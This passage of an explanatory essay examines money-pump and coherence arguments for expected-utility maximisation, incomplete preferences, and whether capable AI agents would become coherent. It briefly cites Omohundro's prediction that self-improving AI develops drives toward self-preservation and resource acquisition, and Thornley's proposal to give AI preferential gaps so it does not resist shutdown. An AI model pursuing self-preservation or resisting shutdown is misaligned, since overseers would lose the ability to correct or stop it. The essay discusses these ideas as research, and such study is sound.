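Another reader pointed out that the model could also become empty, because subagents that can interact in any way could produce almost any pattern of choice. Wentworth agreed that the requirement of unanimity is the main limit on what the model allows. Unanimity rules out cycles, provided we fix the options beforehand. But he also lets us split an option according to how the agent reached it. If someone prefers New York to Boston when she comes from Washington, but Boston to New York when she comes from Philadelphia, he counts "New York from Washington" and "New York from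 Philadelphia" as different states. This may be right for a market, where the traders' wealth differs between such states. But as with Dreier's days of the week, unlimited splitting would explain away any cycle.

### Trading away the vetoes

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about whether such committees would last. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members can gain by giving up some of their vetoes. They use themselves as the example, with these utilities:

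| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they might both gain if each gave up a veto.

Whether they do depends on the offers they expect. Suppose a quarter of the time they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy. The rest of the time they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they keep what they start with, and David's expected utility is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5. If both give up their vetoes, they get anchovy a quarter of the time and pepperoni the rest, and David's expected utility falls to 2.25, so he would refuse that contract.

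Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by making the contract random. Suppose John gives up his veto for certain, and a random draw at the outset determines whether David must give up his, with probability 1/3. The chance of anchovy stays at 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4, but the other 1/4 now goes to pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected utility rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

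After the draw, one ordinal utility function fits the committee. If David has to give up his veto, the ranking is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he keeps it, the committee still won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy, but both rank below sausage and above mushroom, so we can give them the same number. A missing preference rules out a single function only when an option is unranked against two others and one of those two is preferred to the other. Before the contract, anchovy was unranked against mushroom and pepperoni in this way, just as the album is against the egg with and without a dollar. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a random contract can bring a gain in every such case, so that only preferences with a single utility function are stable.

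Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and acknowledge several assumptions. The members must expect the same offers. Otherwise there may be no probabilities both would accept, although they might then bet with each other or buy insurance. The contract must also bind them after the draw. And the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, when each vetoes any immediate loss even if a better offer will follow. That might describe a committee whose rules someone else designed, or an animal whose preferences evolved. If the argument applies to real markets, an outsider could arrange such contracts and charge for them, so Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who deny that markets have a single utility function why they haven't become rich this way.

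Members who looked ahead when trading might not need a contract. If they knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow anchovy, they could accept both trades as a single plan to turn mushroom into pepperoni. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a rule for agents that plan this way. The agent considers the plans its preferences currently permit and chooses any that was not strictly worse than another of these plans at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow this rule without ever carrying out a plan it likes less than another it could have chosen. The result holds even when events are uncertain, and the rule would protect the agent from the usual money pump against incomplete preferences.

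The choices such an agent makes need not gradually fill the gaps in its preferences. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was still free to choose the water. When the agent meets choices it had never considered, its earlier choices can restrict its later ones. Petersen proves that this happens only if the later choices involve new options, and that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the restriction can go.

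Wentworth and Lorell's argument is therefore most convincing for agents that trade without looking ahead. Petersen's theorems show that an agent that plans can keep its gaps without loss, but not that it will. The question has some practical importance because Thornley has proposed giving AI systems such gaps so that they don't resist shutdown.

### Choosing without a best option

The woman with the egg can still use her two functions to rule out any option that another option beats on both. If she can choose from A, A− and B, she should not take A−, the egg without the dollar. But neither A nor B is at least as good as the other, so she has no best option, and her preferences permit either.

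Allowing her to toss a coin can rule out more options. Suppose there is also a painting that u₁ values at 0.5 and u₂ at 1.2. Neither A nor B is better than the painting on both functions, so without a coin she may choose it. But the painting doesn't rank first on either function or on any weighted average of them. If she can toss a coin between A and B, she should not take the painting, because an even chance of A or B is worth 1 on u₁ and 1.5 on u₂, more than the painting on both.

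A set of functions also replaces a fixed rate of exchange with a range. Suppose an hour of free time is worth between £12 and £20 to the nurse, depending on which of her functions is used. She would accept £50 a week less for five more free hours, because the hours are worth at least £60 to her. She would not accept £110 less, because they are worth at most £100. If the job pays £80 less, the hours are worth the loss on some of her functions but not on others, so she has a gap in her preferences, and another £5 a week would not close it. An adviser who insisted on a single price for her time would settle this choice for her without any basis in her preferences.

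This flexibility weakens predictions. Adding a function to the set can remove preferences but never create them, so an observer who added one after every surprising choice could explain almost anything. If two functions ranked 100 jobs independently and at random, they would agree on about half of the 4,950 pairs. Ten such functions would all agree on only about ten pairs. Functions that describe one person should agree much more often than that, but each should still be included only if it fits choices that the others don't.

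## What money-pump arguments establish

The woman who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against her wedding album needs more than one utility function to describe her preferences. Some people think that a sufficiently capable agent would not have preferences like hers, because it would lose things it valued. Their reasoning, the coherence argument, uses the idea of a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one would leave the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

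1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we can represent sufficiently capable agents as maximising expected utility.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a talk published on Self-Aware Systems (2007). He argued that any AI system that improves itself will remove the weaknesses that expose it to loss and end up as a rational economic agent, whether it started out as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he predicted that these systems would also develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

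The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument through examples in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of them, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then an orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. No single value for an orange fits all three trades, because she gave four apples for each orange she received and accepted fewer for each one she gave up. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his examples are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not proofs.

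### Paying to keep the same job

The best-known money pump is for preferences that form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a version from 1955, in which a dean has three contracts on his desk:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

Suppose a dean offers a man three contracts. A has the highest rank and C the lowest, but B pays $500 more than A, and C pays $500 more than B. The man prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank matters more to him than $500, but he prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 more. Starting with A, he pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

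This pump works only if the professor doesn't look ahead. Suppose he knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers. He can see that he would accept the last one and end up with A, having paid $60. So at the second offer he is choosing between that outcome and keeping C, having paid $20. He keeps C. He has paid $20 for a contract he prefers to his original one, so the dean has not exploited him.

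Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way to exploit people who do look ahead. The dean announces three offers at the start. The professor can pay $20 now to keep A and leave. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B for free, and if he refuses that too, C for free. If he refuses all three, he keeps A without paying.

The professor works backwards. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So the first offer amounts to a choice between A less $20 and B, and he pays the $20. He could have kept A for nothing, and he knew every offer in advance. If his preferences stay the same when every contract comes with a small bonus, a longer series of offers can cost him more than a million dollars.

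The argument assumes that the professor keeps the same preferences, trusts himself to act on them later, and considers only the contracts still available at each stage. He could escape by giving up his cycle, but this is no objection, because the argument is meant to show that he should. The argument also assumes that a contract is the same option however he came to hold it. He could deny this by claiming to prefer B to "A, after paying for what I could have kept for nothing". As Dreier pointed out, if we always allowed such redescriptions, no choices could reveal a cycle. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to care about the difference, and argues that it is irrational to care about having been exploited for its own sake. That judgement does not come from the professor's choices.

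### Whether any theorem supports the first premise

The dean's offers show that agents with cyclic preferences can be exploited, but the coherence argument requires that every agent we cannot represent as maximising expected utility can be exploited. Writers often cite theorems for this claim, but *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) argues that none of them proves it.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The theorems are not about dominated strategies, so they do not imply that an agent who breaks an axiom will lose anything.

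Dutch book results do concern losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept and that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who is 60 per cent confident that a coin will land heads and 70 per cent confident that it will land tails might pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 on heads and 70p for a ticket worth £1 on tails. The tickets cost £1.30 together and only one will pay out, so the loss is 30p. An agent is open to losses like this exactly when its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. But these arguments concern which degrees of belief are rational, as Pettigrew explains in *Dutch Book Arguments*. They do not rule out the professor's cycle, since he may be certain what each contract offers.

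The result closest to the first premise is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 6 to someone in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. Taking it maximises expected utility if the chance of rain is above 0.4, and leaving it does if the chance is below 0.4. A leaky umbrella, worth 4 in the rain and 5 in the dry, is dominated by the good one because it is worse in any weather, and it does not maximise expected utility for any chance of rain. Wald's theorem generalises this to policies for acting on observations. A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, none of them zero.

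Wald's theorem, however, assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. If someone cannot compare staying dry with having both hands free, we have no numbers like 6 and 10 to assign to them. So the theorem cannot show that an agent with such a preferential gap will pursue a dominated strategy.

Yudkowsky considered Wald's theorem the real argument for expected utility but did not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* instead gives a money pump for someone who makes the Allais choices, preferring $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether this person gets a prize or nothing. A switch sets the prize to $1 million at A or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million at B, and it starts at A.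 Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to B. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to move it back.

Like the dean's first scheme, this pump fails against someone who looks ahead. A person who knows they would later pay to move the switch back sees that the first penny buys nothing and leaves the switch at A. Gustafsson gives a pump for violations of independence that still works against people who look ahead, but it assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive.

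Some commenters objected that Thornley had shown only that the theorems lack a property nobody should have expected them to have. Rohin Shah pointed out that a brief description of a theorem rarely lists every condition, and he stated a small coherence theorem of his own. It concerns the amount an agent would pay to move from one world to another, which is negative if the agent would have to receive money. Suppose that these amounts never add up to more than zero over a round trip. Then an agent that would pay to move from a first world to a second, and from the second to a third, must demand money to return to the first. Otherwise the three moves would form a money pump.

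Thornley accepted that this is a theorem but replied that it only rules out cycles. The theorem assumes that the agent has a price for every move, but even that does not remove gaps. Suppose the woman would want $50 to swap the egg for the album, and $50 to swap the album for the egg. Every round trip costs the other party $100, so nobody can pump her. Yet she will not make either swap for nothing, and adding a dollar to the egg does not change this. Her prices fit any assignment of dollar values in which the egg and the album are within $50 of each other.

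A reviewer of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argued that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was the wrong target, because the main coherence theorems derive an agent's probabilities instead of assuming them. This difference is real, but deriving probabilities does not supply the missing comparison between the egg and the album. Shah and Thornley agree about what Wald's theorem proves, and Shah had already argued that coherence arguments do not show that an agent must have preferences at all. Much of the dispute is therefore about which theorems to call coherence theorems. The first premise still needs a separate argument for completeness.

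### A pump for the woman with the egg

Ruth Chang suggested a possible argument of this kind in 1997. The woman starts with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers to swap them for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. She has no preference between the options at either stage:

| | If she refuses | If she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | Keeps the egg and a dollar | Gets the album and faces the second offer |
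| Second offer | Keeps the album | Gets the egg alone |

If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the egg but has lost a dollar, though she prefers having both and could have kept them. Unlike the professor, she can avoid this loss, because her preferences also permit her to refuse either offer.

Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss. An agent should not choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. When the second offer comes, she has already turned down the egg with the dollar, which she prefers to the egg alone. So under the rule she should keep the album, and since she does not prefer the egg to the album, keeping it goes against none of her preferences.

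Thornley also shows that the rule never forces her to act against a preference, provided she knows the offers in advance, can predict her later choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would go against her preferences if it excluded Y, because she prefers X to Y, and left her with Z, which she likes less than Y. But then, by transitivity, she also prefers X to Z, so both later options were worse than X. Since she could see this in advance, she would have taken X. The same reasoning works with more than two later options.

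Each assumption is necessary. Suppose she swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, a fire destroys the album, and someone unexpectedly offers her the egg alone. The rule forbids her to take the egg, because she has turned down something better, but it also forbids her to end up with nothing, so she cannot follow it. Or suppose she prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has no preference between X and Z. If she turns down X, the rule makes her choose Z over Y, although she prefers Y.

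### Whether past offers should matter

Under Thornley's rule, two people with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently. The woman must not swap the album for the egg if she got the album by giving up the egg and a dollar, but she may if she inherited it. Gustafsson thinks that how she got the album should not matter, because having turned down the egg and the dollar is a sunk cost once that option is gone, and only her preferences between the remaining options should guide her.

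On this basis, he constructs a pump that she cannot escape simply by looking ahead. Suppose she starts with the egg and $2, and her gap between the egg and the album survives differences of a few dollars. She knows that she will receive these offers in order, and that the series ends when she accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg and $1.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg alone.
3. Swap everything for the album and $1.
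4. Swap everything for the album alone.

If she refuses every offer, she keeps the egg and $2. At the fourth offer, though, she might take the album alone, since she has no preference between it and the egg with $2. So at the third offer she plays safe and takes the album with $1, because refusing could leave her with the album alone and could not get her anything she prefers to the album with $1. At the second offer, then, she would be choosing between the egg alone and the album with $1, and she might take either. So at the first offer she plays safe again and pays $1 for something she could have kept for nothing, because refusing might leave her with only the egg.

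Thornley's rule blocks this pump. At the fourth offer, it forbids choosing the album alone, because she has already turned down the album with $1. At the second, it forbids choosing the egg alone, because she has already turned down the egg with $1. If she refuses the first offer, she will end up with either the egg with $2 or the album with $1. She prefers the egg with $2 to the egg with $1, and she does not consider the album with $1 worse than the egg with $1, so she has no reason to pay.

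*Money-Pump Arguments* concedes that a similar requirement, to follow a plan unless one prefers to depart from it, would block the pump. Gustafsson objects that breaking the plan at the last offer would not be irrational. His objection is a good reason to deny that everyone must follow the requirement, but it does not show that a capable agent won't follow it. At the last offer the woman's preferences don't settle what she should do, so she needs some other way to choose. She could toss a coin, but remembering what she turned down is safer and leaves her no worse off by her own preferences.

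Isaac Levi went further than Thornley. According to Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), which disputes his view, Levi held that arguments of this kind are valid only when they concern choices made at one time. If Levi is right, the argument against the professor's cycle fails because it concerns choices spread over time, but such an argument still works against someone who buys both coin tickets at once.

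Thornley's proof assumes that the woman knows the offers in advance, whereas the theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* allow for uncertain events. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that his rule still closes the gaps in the agent's preferences, but does so at the start, when the agent picks a plan, instead of gradually. But the agent, like the mule that sets off towards the hay, was free to choose differently, so its choices do not show a ranking.

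*Why Not Subagents?* claims that incomplete preferences lead to a dominated strategy, but in its pizza example nobody takes anything from the two committee members. They miss a gain they could have had by signing a random contract. Gustafsson gives a reason to treat missed gains differently from exploitation. In his example, you get an endless series of offers, each of which adds some money to what you have, but if you accept them all, you must give everything back and pay a penalty. Even someone with perfectly consistent preferences has to stop somewhere, and could have had more by stopping later. A missed gain is therefore not always a sign of bad preferences. This does not excuse the committee, which could take its gain by signing a single contract, but it means we cannot treat the committee's loss as equivalent to the professor's.

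### Whether capable agents would avoid every pump

Even if every departure from expected utility were exploitable, capable agents might tolerate some exploitability. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines this possibility for AI systems roughly as capable as people and rejects both premises of the coherence argument.

Bales rejects the first because nobody has a money pump for violations of continuity. The person who would not accept any risk of death for an extra $10 would pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of death, and the same penny to avoid a risk a thousand times smaller. The penny buys some safety, so paying it is not a guaranteed loss, though it might seem excessive. Bales also doubts that a capable AI must avoid such payments. An AI that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay a fixed sum to reduce the chance of that suffering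 by any amount.

His case against the second premise is that complete protection from money pumps would bring few benefits and have real drawbacks. The dean can exploit the professor only because he knows the professor's preferences, wants his money and has the three contracts to offer. Without such a person, the professor may never lose anything. Protection from pumps also wouldn't protect him from fraud, threats or traders who know more about the stock market, which all work on people with perfectly consistent preferences.

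Finding and removing inconsistencies takes effort that could have gone into something else, such as learning about the stock market. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable when an agent describes the world in enough detail. An agent with cyclic preferences may also have reason not to create a successor without them. Suppose an AI has the professor's preferences and designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will spend resources to get A instead of C, which the original AI would regard as worse than useless because it prefers C.

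Bales points out that company boards face intense competition yet often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles just as the nurse's rule of preferring whichever job wins on two of three criteria can. He offers this only as suggestive evidence, and it is quite weak, since a board that votes once on each question might never go through the full cycle. But it does show that an organisation can succeed without removing every pattern that someone could exploit in theory.

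Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to money pumps probably outweigh the benefits. A capable AI might still come close to maximising expected utility in situations that it often meets, or where someone is likely to exploit it. Even then, we could predict little about its behaviour without knowing what it valued, since Shah's construction makes any behaviour fit some utility function. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but he does not develop an argument for this.

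### The preferences that remain

If Thornley's rule defeats the pump for completeness, the other pumps are much weaker too. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes both, and his argument for continuity assumes all three and is still only "almost a money-pump argument". The pump for cycles is the exception, because the dean needs only the professor's three strict preferences.

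Ruling out cycles still allows many patterns of preference, even with three options. For each of the three pairs, an agent may prefer one option, prefer the other or have no strict preference, so there are 27 possible patterns. Two of these are cycles. Of the other 25, 13 can each be represented by a single utility function, if equal numbers represent a lack of strict preference. In six more, the agent prefers one option to another but does not rank the third against either, as with the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album. In the last six, the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has no preference between X and Z, so Thornley's rule may not protect it.

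The professor therefore has a good reason to give up at least one of his three preferences, though he can't tell which one from the dean's offers. The woman doesn't have to give up any of hers. If she knows which offers are coming, she can avoid a money pump just by remembering what she has turned down, so an adviser who wanted her to put a number on the album would need some other reason.

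## Whether real agents become more coherent

People often stay as they are even when they have good reasons to change, so the professor may keep his cycle despite the dean's offers. In her reply to Shah, published by AI Impacts, Katja Grace looks for causes that might make a real agent's preferences more consistent. She accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but she thinks inconsistency can make some kinds of behaviour less likely without ruling any out.

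### Three ways an agent might change

Grace describes three ways agents might become more coherent. An agent might notice its inconsistent preferences and correct them. The process that creates the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, might favour consistency. Or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones. She concentrates on self-correction and expects the other two to work similarly.

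Her main example is an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount in return for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week, or $52 a year more than the original membership cost, and can't go to the morning classes. No single value for the classes fits these choices, because the assistant paid $2 for them and then gave them up for $1.

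An observer could still call the assistant consistent by supposing that it enjoys agreeing to things. Grace replies that this depends on what goes on inside the assistant. Suppose it really wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these differently in each comparison. It is then wasting money that it wants the user to keep, so it has a reason to change how it chooses. An assistant that just likes agreeing has no such reason. The two behave identically at first, but we should expect only the assistant that cares about the money to change its behavior once it sees how much has been spent.

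Grace makes the same point with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The second car will probably drive off once they settle their argument.

If an agent does become more consistent, Grace expects its new preferences to be close to its old ones. Suppose it is indifferent between buying and not buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. It will more likely settle on a price of twelve than develop a desire to ride a dolphin or to make one particular sequence of purchases. It will also waste less, just as a company achieves more with one chief executive than with three who take turns and reverse each other's policies. Grace therefore guesses that agents usually become more goal-directed as they become more consistent.

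An agent that trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days need not change, because it may value red balls more on Tuesdays. But if its owner would never trade more than thirteen, the owner has a reason to modify it. The pressure to change then comes from a conflict between the agent's preferences and the owner's, though each set may be consistent.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that Grace had not explained what an internal preference is. She suggested in a footnote that it might be whatever tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in many circumstances, but Ngo pointed out that this again defines preferences by behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. A doctor might use such a score to decide whom to treat first, but nobody could design an artificial liver by trying to maximise its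 health points. The objection is fair for an unfamiliar machine but matters less for the couple in the car, who can tell us what they are arguing about.

Shah replied that Grace had misread his argument. He had claimed only that intelligence does not imply having goals, whereas her argument starts with an agent that already has some. They came close to agreeing that coherence might turn weak goals into strong ones but gives no reason to expect goals in an agent without any. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accordingly treats whether agents become more coherent as a separate question from how coherent agents behave.

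Neither of them knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace points out that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. This is weak evidence about machines, which people can redesign much faster. She also notes that evolution may have favoured some apparent inconsistency, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

### Training that grades outcomes

In a later comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky defended the second route, through the process that makes the agent. Suppose an agent's preferences among three fruits form a cycle, and each circuit of trades costs it three cents. If developers train the agent by scoring its results, trading in circles will score worse than keeping the first fruit, so training will tend to remove this behavior. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection has affected animals similarly, which is why they mostly behave as if they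 had ranked desires. He adds that a preference for histories full of circular trades would not survive such training either, because an agent acting on it would lose just as much money.

A reply to Yudkowsky's comment divides the case for dangerous AI into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a very capable agent that cares about outcomes will behave in worrying ways. Shah's point was that the second claim is not enough without the first. Yudkowsky's comment supports the first by describing how developers train AI systems, and the reply accepts that they increasingly train them this way. But this is a fact about developers' training practices, which could change, and it doesn't follow from a theorem about coherence.

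Another participant objected that "coherence arguments" had always covered reasoning like Yudkowsky's, so part of the disagreement is about what the term means. The rest is about how widely the pressure toward coherence applies. One side imagined a class of teenagers who run a pretend stock market and care only about making the prices match their favourite silly numbers, leaving many easy profits untaken. The other side answered that these teenagers would soon run out of pretend money, leaving the market to whoever traded consistently. This is Grace's third route, and it works only if some of the class want to make money.

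Training that scores each outcome does more than penalise cycles. The scores are themselves a utility function over those outcomes, written down by the developers, and an agent that learned to maximise them would rank the outcomes consistently. Training may not have this effect if people compare outcomes in pairs. Suppose three judges reward an adviser for recommending whichever of two jobs most of them prefer, and one judge cares about pay, another about how interesting the work is, and the third about location. An adviser that learned to do this perfectly could end up with the same cycle as the nurse.

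### How people resist and respond

People face all three kinds of pressure, yet the Allais choices remain common, and no utilities for the sums of money can fit them. Daniel Ellsberg found another stubborn pattern, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates with an urn of 300 balls. A hundred of them are red, and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball at random, and people choose first between A and B, then between C and D:

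| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £1,000 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £0 | £1,000 |
| D | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If they are maximising expected utility and would rather have £1,000 than nothing, the first preference means they think red is more likely than green. In the second choice, blue pays £1,000 either way, so preferring D means they think green is more likely than red. No probabilities can satisfy both conditions, whatever utilities we assign to the money.

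These examples assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence against this in 1971. They used pairs of bets. For example, one bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the other gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but demand a higher price to sell the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they chose the safer bet.

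Suppose someone prefers the safer of two bets to the riskier one, but asks $4 for the safer bet and $5 for the riskier one. If these prices are what the bets are worth to her, her preferences form a cycle. She prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, values the riskier one the same as $5, prefers $5 to $4, and values $4 the same as the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who set a price start from the largest prize and don't adjust enough for the chance of losing, while people who choose between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. If so, people form their preferences partly in response to the question they are asked.

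In decision field theory, too, a preference forms while a person's attention moves between possible results. If so, the order in which people consider the results can affect what they choose, even if they like each result as much as before. They may then have no stored ranking to repair, and could become more consistent only by changing how they deliberate, for example by always considering the results in the same order.

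A designer may need to see several finished products before forming a preference between them. One reply to Salamon's essay on forms of mind, discussed below, gives the example of a vase that should be strong, light, cheap, large and beautiful. These qualities conflict, and the designer may not know which compromises are acceptable until there are a few vases to compare. According to the reply, engineers often combine all the qualities into one score before they know how to trade them off. Choosing a score that early would make the designer consistent but might produce a vase they don't like.

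Some evidence supports self-correction. For example, people who noticed cycles in their answers to the holiday questionnaire were embarrassed. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment in 1979, partly in the hope of discrediting it, and found that the reversals persisted even when people played for real money. But in 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu repeatedly traded at a profit with people who showed the reversal, and the reversals subsided. People can evidently learn to avoid a particular loss once they have suffered it. It is less clear that this makes them more consistent elsewhere, since the supermarket customers' consistency in the shop did not predict their consistency in experiments.

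### A slime mould's ranking

Natural selection has had much longer to work on the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a brainless single cell that can grow large enough to see and creeps towards food. Light harms it, so it has to trade the quality of food against exposure to light. In 2011, the biologists Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman used this trade-off to test two requirements of a fixed utility function. Preferences must be transitive, and adding an option must not change the organism's preference between the options it already had.

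The slime moulds passed the first test, since their choices between pairs of foods fitted a ranking, but they failed the second. Given a choice between food with 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and food with 5 per cent in the light, they chose each about equally often. Latty and Beekman then added food with only 1 per cent oatmeal, also in the dark. This was plainly worse than the 3 per cent food, and the slime moulds rarely chose it. But they now chose the 3 per cent food roughly three times as often as the 5 per cent food.

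Noise around stable values cannot explain this. In a random utility model, adding a third food cannot increase the share of either of the other two, so the 3 per cent food could not rise above its original half. But if the slime moulds chose the 3 per cent food three times as often as the 5 per cent food, and chose the 1 per cent food less than a third of the time, they must have chosen the 3 per cent food more than half the time.

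The result fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that selection removes cycles, but it also shows that an organism can survive well without a fixed value for each option. Comparing foods with whatever else is nearby might be easier for a single cell than keeping an absolute scale. The method would usually work, and the mistakes it causes might rarely matter outside a laboratory.

### When consistency costs too much

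Removing inconsistencies takes effort, as Bales pointed out, and may not be worth it. Suppose the nurse wants to be sure her preferences among 100 jobs contain no cycle. Sorting the jobs is quick only because it assumes that the comparisons she skips would be consistent with the ones she makes. To check that assumption, she would have to make nearly all 4,950 comparisons, which would take more than 80 hours at a minute each. If a cycle would cost her £60 and there is one chance in a hundred that anyone will ever exploit it, the expected loss is 60p. She would do better to spend the time asking about working conditions at a few of the jobs.

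Storing consistent beliefs and utilities can be even harder than finding them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a hypothetical robot with opinions about only 50 independent propositions. These can be true or false in 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Storing a probability and a utility for each combination would require more than 2 quadrillion numbers, and the robot would have to revise many of them whenever it learned something.

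If the robot cares about only 20 of the propositions and can score each one separately, 40 numbers are enough to specify its utilities. But as with the rooms and floors of a flat, separate scores might produce consistent utilities that misrepresent what it wants. An agent with limited memory may have to choose between a simple utility function that gets some of its preferences wrong and a collection of rules that sometimes conflict.

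Calculation also takes time. The number 82,717 is the product of the primes 181 and 457. This follows from arithmetic that most people know, so an ideally rational agent would be certain of it. But someone offered £100 to find the factors in ten seconds will probably fail for lack of time, and wanting the money more would not help much.

An agent, like the expert billiard player, may do well without calculating, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that stopping to calculate can be a mistake. Suppose someone at a junction can turn left, turn right, or sit down to work out which is better. If turning left has the higher expected utility, sitting down and then turning left is worse, because she goes the same way after wasting some effort. A real person may not know which turn is better, so thinking has some value, but it is worth doing only while the expected improvement in her choice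 exceeds the utility she loses by thinking. If two jobs cannot differ by more than 0.02 in utility and she would lose 0.03 by spending a week comparing them, she should pick one without comparing them.

People also avoid calculation by relying on habits, following orders, copying others and sticking to plans. The textbook argues that these may be efficient ways of maximising expected utility, particularly if people also value keeping to them. Someone who has decided to walk to the shop need not reconsider at every step unless something surprising happens. Such rules can make people look inconsistent in unusual cases, as when someone keeps to a plan after its purpose has disappeared. That person may still have been right to adopt the habit of sticking to plans.

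The textbook suggests that Ellsberg's choices may have a similar origin. The chance of winning is exactly one third with A and two thirds with D, but with B and C people have to estimate the number of green or blue balls. Choosing the known chances saves that effort and doesn't seem to lower the expected payoff, which is about the same for A and B, and for C and D. To fit this into expected utility theory, we would have to count "£1,000 from a gamble with known chances" as a different outcome from "£1,000". Redefining outcomes this way risks explaining away any inconsistency, but we could test the explanation by checking whether the preference weakens when people get help with the calculation.

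If inconsistency persists because removing it takes a lot of effort, agents should be most consistent where mistakes are frequent and serious. Some AI systems already adjust the precision of their calculations to how much is at stake. A reader of Grace's essay added that an agent facing a money pump might also find an easy way to avoid it. The professor, for instance, could refuse to deal with the dean a second time. That would protect his money without changing his cyclic preferences, and it would remove most of the pressure to change them.

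### Other forms a mind might take

So far, becoming more coherent has meant moving closer to maximising a single fixed utility function. Salamon (2024), in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, suggests that an agent that does this, called a VNM-agent after von Neumann and Morgenstern, may be only one of several stable forms a mind can grow into. Salamon compares the theorems behind this ideal to physics problems that assume a frictionless surface. The theorems leave out certain complications, and other simplifying assumptions might lead to a different ideal.

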